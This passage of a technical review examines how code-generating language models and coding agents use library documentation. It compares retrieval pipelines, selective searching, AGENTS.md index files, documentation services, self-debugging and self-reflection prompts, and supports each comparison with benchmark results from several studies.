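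GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, declined the most. When the page it received was right half the time, the share of its calls to common functions that were valid fell from 93.7% to 54.6%. Its scores on common, intermediate and rare functions were all between 48% and 55%, about what one would expect if the model follows whatever page it receives. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the model was instructed to use the information as a reference.

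With the right page still present half the time, StarCoder2-3B recovered part of its loss on common functions when the prompt held two or more pages. The researchers suggest that a wrong page is particularly misleading when it is the only page set against what the model learned in training.

Later experiments found smaller losses. On GitChameleon, all ten models tested both with and without retrieval did better with it, although the search missed many pages and the libraries were well known. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, retrieval raised success even on Pandas, from 56% to 80%. Both studies gave the models several pages at once, and the models' scores without retrieval left more room for improvement than GPT-4o's 94%. Neither study varied the retriever's accuracy, so the results can't establish how accurate retrieval must be to help newer models.

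Bad documents can still mislead newer models. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, a single outdated document misled GPT-5.5 on most medical questions. That document openly contradicted the model, so it was more like an old reference page than a page for a neighbouring function. If wrong pages also do some harm on GitChameleon, the estimates for GPT-4.1 with perfect retrieval are too low.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

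If documentation helps on unfamiliar functions and hurts on familiar ones, a system can skip the search when the model seems likely to get the call right without it. Jain and colleagues tried two signals for when to do this, both taken from the model's first draft.

An index lookup is one way to decide when to retrieve documentation. The system checks whether the drafted function is in the list of documented functions and searches only if it isn't there. For StarCoder2-3B, this removed the losses on common functions, but valid calls to rare ones dropped from 46.1% to 36.0%. The lookup cannot catch a draft that calls an existing but wrong function, or the right function with wrong arguments.

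The other signal is the model's confidence, measured as the lowest probability it gave to any token in the function's name. The researchers combined the two signals by searching whenever the function was missing from the index or the confidence was below 0.8. The retriever was again right half the time.

| Model | Valid calls, no search (%) | Valid calls, always searching (%) | Valid calls, searching when unsure (%) | Searches on common functions (%) | Searches on rare functions (%) |
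|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 47.0 | 53.9 | 63.3 | 21.0 | 74.2 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 53.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 21.0 | 70.4 |
| Granite-Code-20B | 59.5 | 57.4 | 66.4 | 15.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 61.6 | 60.3 | 69.6 | 20.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 51.5 | 74.6 | 3.4 | 50.6 |

Always searching helped the two models with the lowest baselines and hurt the other three. Selective searching helped all five, by 7 to 16 points. GPT-4o almost never searched for common functions but searched for about half of the rare ones. Its valid calls on rare functions rose from 38.6% to 55.4%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same tasks, using StarCoder2-3B, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The approach also doesn't make up for a weak retriever. StarCoder2-3B reached 55.0% using the index lookup with the weak retriever, compared with 87.1% when the page was always right.

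Both signals can miss outdated calls. In the seaborn example, the model wrote `violinplot` with `bw=1.5`. The lookup would pass this call because the function exists, and the model's confidence in the name is probably high because the name appeared many times in its training data. Neither check covers the argument, which is where the mistake is. An index of functions and parameters for the installed version would catch a removed parameter, but seaborn 0.13.0 still lists `bw` in the signature, so the index would also have to record deprecations.

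### Which retriever finds the page

Chen and colleagues compared three retrievers on their little-used libraries: BM25, the open embedding model GTE, and the OpenAI embedding model that Misra and colleagues used for GitChameleon. Each function had one page, so recall at five was equal to $r$, the share of tasks for which the right page was among the top five. BM25 scored between 0.72 and 0.94, depending on the library and on what the researchers had altered in the pages. The OpenAI model scored between 0.21 and 0.72, and GTE did worse.

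BM25 benefited from the code that each page's example shared with the task. When the researchers deleted the examples, no retriever found the right page for more than 33% of tasks. In the test on 133 Ivy functions whose pages showed a different example, BM25's recall dropped sharply, and it did about as well as the OpenAI model.

The best retriever depends on whether the query and the documentation share vocabulary. In Zhou and colleagues' early experiments, BM25 did well on requests phrased like the manuals and very badly on questions in programmers' own words. A coding tool that searches with a half-written program is closer to the first case, while a chat assistant that searches with a user's request is closer to the second.

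Deleting the parameter lists from the documentation pages slightly improved recall for all three retrievers, presumably because parameter descriptions are so similar across functions that they do little to identify the page. Wrong function names and parameters in the pages barely affected BM25. An outdated page is therefore about as easy to find as a current one, and recall doesn't measure whether the page matches the installed version.

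### Lookalike pages

Chen and colleagues ran every task with no page, with five pages and with the exact page alone, so their averages can be used to test the formula. Solving it for recall $r$ gives 0.72 for Polars and 0.68 to 0.69 for Ibis, GeoPandas, Ivy and Pandas. BM25's actual recall was at least 0.72. Five pages that included the right one therefore helped somewhat less than the right page alone, because of the other four pages.

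The larger Qwen model's choice of `ends_with` over `starts_with` shows how this happens. The two Polars functions do nearly the same thing, take the same kind of argument and return the same type of result. Their pages share almost every word, so if one ranks highly for a query, the other will too.

Chen and colleagues also report that the larger Qwen model failed 11.8% of tasks, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 13.9%, because BM25 missed the page. These figures appear to cover tasks that the models failed both without documentation and with five pages, but passed with the exact page. A task like the `starts_with` one would also fit, so the figures probably include some failures caused by lookalikes. They are a reasonable measure of what a perfect retriever could add, since it would remove both the misses and the lookalikes, but they don't measure how often BM25 missed the page.

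Majdoub and colleagues try to remove lookalikes after the search. Their system extracts import statements and short usage examples from the code in the documentation instead of passing whole web pages to the model. Another component then discards whatever is outdated, redundant or unrelated to the task. This filtering can raise precision, but it can't add a page the search missed, and it can discard the right one.

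### Tasks that need several pages

Most of these experiments ask for a single function. When a task needs several, as Zhang and colleagues' tasks do, a retriever is much less likely to find every page than any one page. If it found each page 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all of them for $0.9^{4.6} \approx 62\%$ of the `ndonnx` tasks and $0.9^{6.7} \approx 49\%$ of the `numba-cuda` tasks. Returning too few pages also limits recall. A system that returns three pages for a task that needs seven cannot have a recall above 3/7, or 43%, however good its ranking is.

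Even perfect retrieval would have helped little on these tasks. Exact specifications raised Llama-3.1-70B's success on the `numba-cuda` tasks by only about 8 points ($s_1 - s_0$). A retriever that delivered everything needed half the time would add about 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 187 tasks. *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports a similar limit for private-library tasks. Even with every required page in the prompt, every model passed fewer than 60% of tasks on the first attempt. One of the failed programs called `ndx.average`, which was in neither the supplied documentation nor the library.

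### Replacements that nobody wrote down

A retriever can only return what someone has written. When maintainers remove a function without naming a replacement, or mention the change in a single line of a long changelog, even a retriever that ranks perfectly may return nothing useful.

He and Xiao searched changelogs for old and new API names. Only 38 of 165 sampled releases from 33 Python libraries had a section for deprecations. Some of the others probably had nothing to deprecate, but the researchers had to search the remaining text for words such as "moved", "instead" and "replaced" to find deprecations listed elsewhere. Their 830 pairs include only changes for which the changelog named both the old API and its replacement, so they can't be used to measure how often maintainers leave the replacement out.

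Searching the documentation near the old API finds only some replacements. The replacement was in the same module as the old API for 79.9% of methods, 55.6% of functions and 39.1% of classes. Some migration tools instead compare source code and suggest the function most similar to the old one. He and Xiao found that the true replacement's rank among the candidates shifts from release to release, because the replacement and the other candidates keep changing. The similarity measures they compared agreed on the direction of the trend in only about 60% of cases.

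### Requests the library cannot meet

Sometimes the library has no function for the task. One GitChameleon problem asks for the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability in PyTorch 1.9.0, but Misra and colleagues point out that PyTorch only added its own function for this, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, in version 1.11. A search of the 1.9.0 documentation returns the most closely related pages, which don't indicate that the model should use SciPy instead. The problem statement did suggest trying another library.

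*Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models notice when the retrieved pages are not enough. Its 1,016 examples each pair a request with descriptions of three functions. Programmers labelled 283 examples answerable, 241 partly answerable and 492 unanswerable. The libraries were ones the models were unlikely to know, including a private platform for compressing neural networks and versions of NumPy and Pandas with the names changed. To make many of the unanswerable examples, the researchers replaced the right function with a similar one, as happens when a search misses the right page and returns a distractor.

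Three models from 2023 and 2024 sorted the examples with 31% to 37% accuracy, about the same as random guessing (33%). Training one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, on the task raised its accuracy from 36.9% to 46.7%, but labelling every request unanswerable would have scored 48.4%. Adding one labelled example of each type to the prompt helped substantially. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but an unanswerable request can easily lead a model to write plausible code for a function that doesn't exist. In one example, a user asks for code to create a web page with a compression platform, and the model writes some.

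A request is labeled unanswerable if the supplied descriptions are insufficient, even if the model could answer it from training. This is a weakness for popular libraries, because a system that refused all such requests would discard correct code along with invented code. Kim and colleagues note that the most accurate classifier did not always lead to the best generated code.

Another possible remedy is to generate the missing documentation from source code. This works for signatures and defaults, which the code contains, but not for rules that the code does not yet follow. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in which a coding agent had to change how a program handled denials. An automatic tool had documented the existing behaviour, in which the outcome depended on order. The agent did no better with those pages than with none, because the rule it had to implement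 was not in the code.

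## Coding agents that look documentation up themselves

A retrieval pipeline always gives the model some documentation, whereas a coding agent starts with only the task and its tools, and looks documentation up only if it chooses to. For the seaborn violin plot, the agent has to recognize that the `bw=1.5` it learned in training may be out of date. It then has to find the page for version 0.13.0, although a web search may return pages for other versions or old forum answers. It has to read far enough to find that two new parameters have replaced `bw`, and use one of them instead.

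Unlike a pipeline, an agent can also search again when the first results don't help, open the installed library's source code, or run a draft and read the warnings. Any of these could settle a version question in seconds, but agents often don't use them.

### Web search on GitChameleon

Misra and colleagues tested three models as web-searching agents on the 328 GitChameleon problems. They built the agents with smolagents, an open-source framework in which a model plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. Each agent searched with the DuckDuckGo search engine, the answer service Perplexity, or Google's Gemini with access to Google Search. In half of the runs, the agent could also run programs and see their output in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the required library versions.

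| Model | Search tool | Success without sandbox (%) | Success with sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DuckDuckGo | 41.7 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Perplexity | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | DuckDuckGo | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Perplexity | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini | 44.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | DuckDuckGo | 23.9 | 33.2 |
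| GPT-4o | Perplexity | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 25.4 | 50.0 |

Search alone did not help. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems with no tools and between 44% and 47% with search, while GPT-4o's score fell from 49.1% to between 24% and 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no published score without tools, but it solved 49.4% when a pipeline gave it three pages, more than in any of its runs with search alone.

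Misleading pages probably explain little of the fall in GPT-4o's score. Its API hit rate was 46.5% without tools and between 43% and 47% with search, so its code named the right functions about as often as before, but far less of that code worked. Something about working as an agent seems to have damaged the code, perhaps the long transcript or the format of the final answer.

The sandbox raised the score in eight of the nine pairs of runs. The paper reports an increase in all nine, but Gemini 1.5 Pro with Perplexity lost two points. At best, the sandbox only brought GPT-4o back to its score without any tools. The researchers did not test an agent with a sandbox and no search, so the table doesn't show how much search contributed. It may have contributed little, since Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62.5% without search when it could see the error from a short visible test.

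Misra and colleagues also ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it solved 54.0% of the problems, compared with 50.0% for the model alone and 56.7% for the model with three retrieved pages. With GPT-5 mini it solved 36.3%. In one failure, the agent had to decode a string of bytes with version 3.0.0 of LightGBM, a machine-learning library. It called `lightgbm.compat.decode`, which doesn't exist in that version, instead of `decode_string`. If LightGBM 3.0.0 was installed, the agent could have found the right name with one command to list the module's contents.

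### Commercial assistants and a search that found nothing

The researchers also tested finished products, including Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, and Cline, which runs inside a code editor. All of them could access the internet and run terminal commands. The table compares the products' scores with those of the same models working alone and in the retrieval pipeline.

| Model | No tools (%) | Three retrieved pages (%) | In a coding assistant (%) |
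|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 (Goose), 54.6 (Cline) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 48.8 (Claude Code), 44.8 (Cline) |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 36.9 (Goose) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 42.1 (Cline) |

No assistant beat the pipeline, and GPT-4.1 was the only model that did better in an assistant than alone. The paper also lists 54.6% for GPT-4.1-nano in Cline, but that row repeats nearly all of GPT-4.1's figures and is probably a copying error.

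The comparison favours the pipeline, which had only a small pool of documents to search. The assistants had to search the whole web for documentation of old library versions, and most documentation sites show the latest version first. The assistants may also have searched only rarely, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

In one case, the commercial assistant Zencoder searched three times and still failed. The task was to compute a Bessel function with PyTorch 1.10, using PyTorch's own function if that version had one and another library otherwise. PyTorch 1.10 has one, `torch.special.i0`, but Zencoder found no page that confirmed this for version 1.10, so it wrote the function itself. For inputs of 15 or more it used the approximation $e^x/\sqrt{2\pi x}$, which is about 0.6% too low at $x = 20$, while the test allowed an error of about 0.001%.

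Zencoder could more easily have used the same function from SciPy, since the instructions allowed another library. It could also have used a line of Python to check whether an installed package contained a given function. Writing numerical code by hand is risky even for people. The more exact formula that Misra and colleagues suggest as a repair has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which would roughly double the error.

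### Documentation the agent can open, and an index it always sees

Next.js, a framework for building websites, is a harder test than GitChameleon because its version 16 introduced functions that were missing from the training data of early-2026 models. In January 2026, *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, compared ways of giving an agent the documentation for these functions.

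One way was a skill, a package of instructions and documentation that an agent can open when it decides it needs to. The other was `AGENTS.md`, a text file in the project's main folder that the agent's software adds to every prompt. Vercel put an index of about 8 kilobytes in this file, listing where to find each page of the Next.js documentation in a local copy. The index also included the instruction "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning".

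| Set-up | Pass rate (%) | Code builds (%) | Passes style checks (%) | Passes tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53 | 84 | 95 | 63 |
| Skill available | 53 | 84 | 89 | 58 |
| Skill, with instructions to use it | 79 | 95 | 100 | 84 |
| Index in `AGENTS.md` | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the optional skill, the agent did no better than without documentation, and in 56% of cases it never opened the skill. When Vercel added an instruction to use the skill, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tasks.

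The wording of the instruction affected the agent's results. When told that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and then paid too little attention to the project. On a task about the new `'use cache'` feature, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the project's configuration file. When told to explore the project before opening the skill, it wrote the page correctly and made the configuration change.

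Vercel does not state the number of tasks, but every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 19, so the four set-ups probably passed 10, 10, 15 and 19 tasks. The gap between no documentation and the index is too large to be chance. The four-task gap between the skill with instructions and the index is less certain, because chance would produce one that big about one time in ten. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, but the evidence is a difference of one task in the style checks and one in the tests.

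Vercel attributes the index's success partly to the agent having no decision to make, but the index listed only the locations of the pages, so the agent still had to choose to open them. Unlike the skill, the index was always visible, but it also had a different format and instruction, and Vercel did not test these differences separately.

Vercel also has an interest in the outcome, since it wrote the tasks and the documentation and gains if agents write good Next.js code. But its staff had expected skills to perform best. Vercel doesn't name the model in its post.

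### How much the wording mattered

The Next.js developers tested the index's instruction on a task that did not mention the feature it required. The request was to log every request to the console. In Next.js 16 that code belongs in a file called `proxy.ts`, which replaced the older `middleware.ts`. The note on the code change, Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, gives these results:

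| Instruction in `AGENTS.md` | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Prefer retrieval-led reasoning | 0% |
| Critical: must read the documentation | About 20–40% |
| What you remember about Next.js is wrong for this project | 6 of 6 runs |

The instruction that failed every time here is the one that accompanied the 100% result in Vercel's comparison. Agents ignored it and wrote `middleware.ts`. A likely reason, in line with Cipollone and colleagues' argument, is that a request to log something seems routine, so nothing prompts the agent to check. The developers think the third wording succeeded because it makes the model doubt itself, but that is a guess. One task is very little evidence for a general rule about wording, but it shows that 100% on one set of tasks doesn't mean an agent will always read the documentation.

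### Shipping the documentation with the library

In March 2026 the Next.js developers put the full documentation inside the package as plain text files. They did this because, according to their announcement (Next.js, 2026), agents often don't recognise when they should search. New projects now come with an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for agents to read the documentation before writing code.

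Because the documentation comes with the library, upgrading the library also upgrades the documentation, and the agent doesn't have to find the right version. It also works offline. According to the October 2026 Next.js guide, versions 16.3 and later automatically add the instruction to existing projects when a coding agent starts the development server. The instruction currently opens with the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and tells the agent to heed deprecation notices.

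The Next.js developers still publish skills for jobs with many steps, such as moving a whole site to a new caching system. In a small later comparison on such jobs, they report a score of 7 out of 7 with a skill and 6 out of 7 with the packaged documentation, but they call these results only directional.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* shows a larger run from 17 March 2026, with 12 agents and 21 tasks.

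| Model | Success without documentation (%) | Success with documentation via `AGENTS.md` (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 86 | 100 |
| GPT 5.4 | 86 | 95 |
| Cursor Composer 2.0 | 76 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 67 | 90 |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 86 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 52 | 86 |
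| MiniMax M2.7 | 52 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 52 |

With the documentation, every agent improved, and the average rose from 64% to 88%. Four agents solved all 21 tasks. Kimi K2.5 solved seven more tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 six more and MiniMax M2.7 only two more, so weaker models did not always gain more.

According to a footnote, the last column of the results shows the additional tasks that passed when agents had the documentation. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the developers may have rerun only the failed tasks and added the new successes. In that case, the score could not have gone down, and a second attempt would have raised it somewhat even without documentation. But a gain of six or seven tasks is probably too large to come entirely from retries.

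Models have improved quickly since then. Nuxt, another web framework, publishes a similar table for its own tasks, *AI Agent Evaluations*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 solve 100% of the tasks and GPT 6.2 Astra solves 97%. On the first try, the three solve 97%, 97% and 84%. The table doesn't compare runs with and without documentation, so the high scores could come from better training data, better use of documentation or both. They suggest that a framework's own short tasks are becoming too easy to measure the effect of documentation on the strongest agents.

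### What agents read without being told

Tests like Vercel's use tasks chosen to need documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, instead analysed 557 sessions of ordinary work from a public collection of transcripts that developers had contributed. Of the 94,813 actions recorded in these sessions, such as reading a file or running a test, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documentation.

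Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` accounted for 35.4% of the documentation actions, and notes agents had written for their own use, such as plans, for another 25.1%, so most of that documentation was not about libraries. API references accounted for 40 actions, or 1.3%, and changelogs for 22.

Agents rarely read documentation first when they hit an error. Gao and Chen found 2,034 points at which a test, a build or a tool failed. The agent's first response was to read documentation in 109 of them (5.4%), to read code in 31% and to repeat the same action in 20%. Reading documentation may have been the better choice. It led to a fix in 7 of the 11 cases with a known outcome, compared with 39 of 159 for reading code, but 11 cases are too few to tell.

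These counts understate how much library documentation agents read. Gao and Chen could see only when agents read files in the project's folder, including copies of other packages stored there. They couldn't see when agents read web pages or the descriptions programmers write inside source code, and most projects don't keep their libraries' reference pages in the project's folder. The results are better evidence about how agents respond to errors than about how often they look up an API.

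In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents without internet access a folder containing a library's source code, examples and documentation, and recorded which files each agent opened. Their benchmark has 242 programming problems based on 15 well-established libraries in four languages. With a short prompt that only asked it to use the library and write little code, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, did not access the folder in 24% of its attempts. In another 24%, it only listed the files or checked the version number.

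All the attempts that skipped the folder involved well-known libraries. Luna skipped it in 76% of its attempts with Pandas, and in 92% of the solutions from attempts that skipped the folder, it imported the library from memory. This is reasonable when the library hasn't changed, but it is also how outdated calls get into code. Models have the most old usage to remember for the libraries they are least likely to look up.

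When Luna searched the files, it mostly looked for names it had already learned. Between 64% and 87% of its search terms looked like names from code, and at most 20% shared a word with the task. This works well for some version problems. For instance, searching for `bw` in seaborn 0.13.0 would find a parameter marked as deprecated. But this kind of search does not work for a new function with an unfamiliar name. With the short prompt, Luna never saw 36% of the functions and other named parts of the library that the reference solutions used.

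### Does more reading lead to better code?

Orlanski and colleagues also varied Luna's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it finishes. In their main prompt, they told the agent to go through the documentation and examples first and match each requirement to something in the library.

| Prompt | Reasoning effort | Library files read per attempt | Tests passed (%) |
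|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Low | 2.0 | 51.4 |
| Detailed | Medium | 5.7 | 69.6 |
| Detailed | High | 14.8 | 84.5 |
| Short | High | 3.5 | 85.9 |

In the first three rows, reading and success rise together, and the average cost per problem rises from about 2 to 15 cents. In the last row, with the short prompt and high effort, Luna read about a quarter as many files and passed just as many tests. This suggests that the higher success came from the extra effort, which probably helped with the programming itself, rather than from reading. Reading did make the programs simpler, because Luna used 78% of the library functions and other parts used in the reference solutions, up from 55%.

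The researchers designed every problem to be solvable without the library, and agents with no library also passed about 86% of the tests. The benchmark therefore can't show how much reading documentation helps when a program has to call a changed API. Vercel's tasks come closer to testing that, despite their size and origin.

Low effort did cause one kind of error that matters for new APIs. Luna often decided that the library lacked a feature before looking for it. In a sample of 150 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, only 22% to 38% of such claims came after a search for the feature. One problem used tantivy, a Rust search engine library, and required stemming, which reduces words such as "running" to "run". At low effort, Luna searched for "Stemmer" but kept only the first 100 lines of the results. The relevant lines came later, so Luna concluded that tantivy had no built-in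 stemming and scored 0. In all six attempts at medium and high effort, Luna found the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

Of the eight models tested with the short prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but opened only 1.4 library files per attempt, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Stronger models may remember these popular libraries better, which would make them more accurate on stable APIs but less likely to check the ones that have changed.

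### Pages that agents receive without their text

Even when an agent visits a documentation site, it may not receive the text. Many sites send an almost empty page with JavaScript that fills in the content in the browser. A tool that downloads the page without running the JavaScript gets almost none of that content.

Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, set up a documentation site, asked nine coding agents to fetch a page from it, and recorded their requests in February and March 2026. Only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Windsurf, Junie and Antigravity used simple download tools. GitHub Copilot's requests were labelled as coming from a browser, but they didn't run the page's JavaScript either.

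Borysenko inferred the problem from the software that made the requests. The test site did not depend on JavaScript, so Borysenko did not observe an agent receiving an empty page. An agent with a separate browser tool could still read a site that depends on JavaScript. Agents change quickly, and some of the nine may work differently by now.

Website owners can offer a simpler version. One proposal is a file called `llms.txt`, which lists a site's most important pages for language models. The test site had one, but none of the nine agents requested it, possibly because the prompt already contained the address of the page to fetch. A more direct solution is to send plain text to any program that asks for it. The Next.js site does this for each documentation page and also offers a text version at the page's address with `.md` added.

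### Documentation services

Other developers run services that find the documentation for the agent. Borysenko mentions Context7, an open-source project that supplies current documentation and code examples for specific library versions. Agents usually reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Such a service can take over the search for the right version and avoid the JavaScript problem, but the agent still has to decide to call it, as with Vercel's skill.

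Much of the evidence on these services comes from the companies that run them. Nia tested its own service on Vercel's public Next.js tasks. Claude Code passed 58% of them alone and 80% with the service. Nia advertises this gain of 22 percentage points as a 38% improvement, which is the relative increase. The Next.js developers report a similar average gain, 24 points, from documentation that comes free with the package, though not with the same agents.

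An independent study found a larger gain, but in a more specialised setting. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested three models on writing programs that schedule work in factories and warehouses. The programs had to use a constraint solver, a tool that searches for a schedule satisfying a set of rules. The models could mostly describe the problem correctly in mathematical terms, and their main difficulty was writing code for the solver. The researchers built an MCP server that let agents search the solver's documentation and examples, and check that a function existed before using it.

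With a single request and no tools, 14.8% of the programs ran correctly as written, compared with 59.3% for a group of cooperating agents with the documentation server. These percentages fit 8 and 32 programs out of 54. The agents' rate was 80.6% on the four simpler scheduling problems, which leaves about 3 successes in 18 attempts on the two warehouse problems with the most interdependent parts. The agents also split the work into stages, with one for the mathematical description and another for the code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the documentation.

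## What repairs the failures that documentation leaves

Experiments that add one remedy at a time make failures easier to diagnose than systems that, like the scheduling agents, combine several. A model that fixes its code after reading an error message had a problem besides a missing page, and a model that fixes it after being told to check its work already had the information it needed.

### Showing the model its error

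Misra and colleagues tried self-debugging on the GitChameleon problems without documentation in the prompt. When its code failed the visible test, the model received the error and its own explanation of the code. The table compares the gains with those from three retrieved pages. The last two columns show how much higher the success rate was on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

| Model | No help (%) | After self-debugging (%) | Gain from self-debugging (points) | Gain from retrieved pages (points) | Visible–hidden gap before (points) | Visible–hidden gap after (points) |
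|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 61.3 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65.9 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 65.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 67.1 | 18.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 61.3 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 64.9 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
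| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 68.0 | 23.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.2 | 60.4 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 67.7 | 33.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Self-debugging helped all ten models more than retrieved documentation pages did, with average gains of 20 and 7 points respectively. The weakest models gained the most. GPT-4.1-nano improved little with retrieved pages, but it overtook GPT-4.1 when given the error message.

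With retrieved pages, the API hit rate, which is the share of solutions that call every function in the reference solution, rose by 5.7 points on average. With self-debugging it rose by only 1.6 points, although the success rate rose almost three times as much. This suggests that the pages changed which functions the models called, while the error messages mostly changed how the models called them or led to a workaround that the reference solution doesn't use. The hit rate can't distinguish a corrected call from a workaround because it ignores arguments.

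In one such workaround, GPT-4.5 had to compute the matrix exponential, a matrix counterpart of $e^x$, for every matrix in a batch, using SciPy 1.8.1. It gave the whole batch to `scipy.linalg.expm`, saying that SciPy should handle batches naturally. Later versions do, but version 1.8.1 takes one matrix at a time and stopped with the message "expected a square matrix". On the second attempt, GPT-4.5 called the function once per matrix and stacked the results, and this code passed. Although the message contained nothing about versions or batches, it was enough because the model knew the function well and had one detail wrong.

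Success rose the most on new features, the hardest kind of change, from 25–50%, depending on the system, to 50–65%. Retrieval is poorly suited to functions that the stated version lacks, but running code that calls them produces an error.

Changing the model or tidying the code would have fixed far fewer failures. The models mostly passed and failed the same problems, so Misra and colleagues expect little benefit from combining the models' answers. Automatic formatting tools improved the style of the coding assistants' solutions but did not change any success rates.

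### Why the comparison is uneven

The visible test checks the exact behaviour the problem is about, and a retriever gets nothing comparable. The message from a failed test can contain the answer. In the violin plot problem, the benchmark's message lists `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` as the parameters to use instead of `bw`. If the visible test returns that message, the model receives the relevant line of the documentation.

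Self-debugging also gave the models a second attempt, but only on problems they had failed, so it could not break a correct solution. The retrieval run replaced every solution, including the correct ones.

Some repairs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In the worst case in the table, GPT-4.1 passed about 91 more visible tests after self-debugging but solved only about 49 more problems on the hidden tests. Across the ten models, self-debugging raised the visible pass rate by 25 points and the hidden pass rate by 20, so about four fifths of the improvement carried over to the hidden tests.

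Outside a benchmark, code often has no tests, so the model gets an error only if the outdated call fails. A debugging loop that relies on crashes would leave `bw=1.5` in place because seaborn 0.13.0 still accepts it. Self-debugging therefore works best for removed functions and invalid arguments, and poorly for outdated calls that still run.

Misra and colleagues did not combine retrieval with self-debugging. For GPT-4.1, the retrieved pages repaired a net 33 problems and the error messages a net 49. If these were all different problems, GPT-4.1 would solve about 73% with both remedies. If the error messages already repair everything the pages do, it would stay at 63%. The agents with web search and a sandbox come closest to a combination, but they scored below 63%.

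### Checking the code without running it

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models could find their own mistakes when they had the documentation in the prompt but could not run the code. They first added a chain-of-thought instruction, which asked the model to analyse the update note and the documentation before writing. They then added a self-reflection instruction, with a list of checks to make afterwards. For a deprecated function, the model had to confirm that the old function did not appear, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented and that the code was valid Python. If a check failed, the model had to rewrite the snippet.

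The table counts the snippets that adopted the update and ran, over all eleven models.

| Kind of update | Note and documentation | With chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 362 of 495 (73%) | 381 (77%) | 384 (78%) |
| Modification | 699 of 1,408 (50%) | 732 (52%) | 836 (59%) |
| Addition | 651 of 1,067 (61%) | 671 (63%) | 774 (73%) |
| Total | 1,712 of 2,970 (58%) | 1,784 (60%) | 1,994 (67%) |

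The paper reports that the two instructions improved the executable rate by 11.33% overall, 16.8% on modifications and 17.5% on additions. These are relative improvements. In percentage points, the rate rose by 7.5 overall, from 66.4% to 73.9%, and by about 10 on modifications and about 11 on additions.

Nearly all of the gain was on modified and new APIs, and self-reflection produced most of it. Chain-of-thought added only 72 running snippets. On GitChameleon, where the models had no documentation to reason about, it lowered the scores of seven of the ten models in the earlier table, and GPT-4.1-nano fell from 33.8% to 11.9%.

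A few models account for much of the improvement. On new APIs, self-reflection added 103 running snippets, all from the four DeepSeek-R1 models, while the total for the other seven models stayed at 518. On modifications, 41 of the 104 additional snippets came from CodeLlama-13B, whose score had oddly dropped sharply when it received the documentation. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, produced 195 running snippets out of 270 (72%) with documentation alone and 215 (80%) with both instructions.

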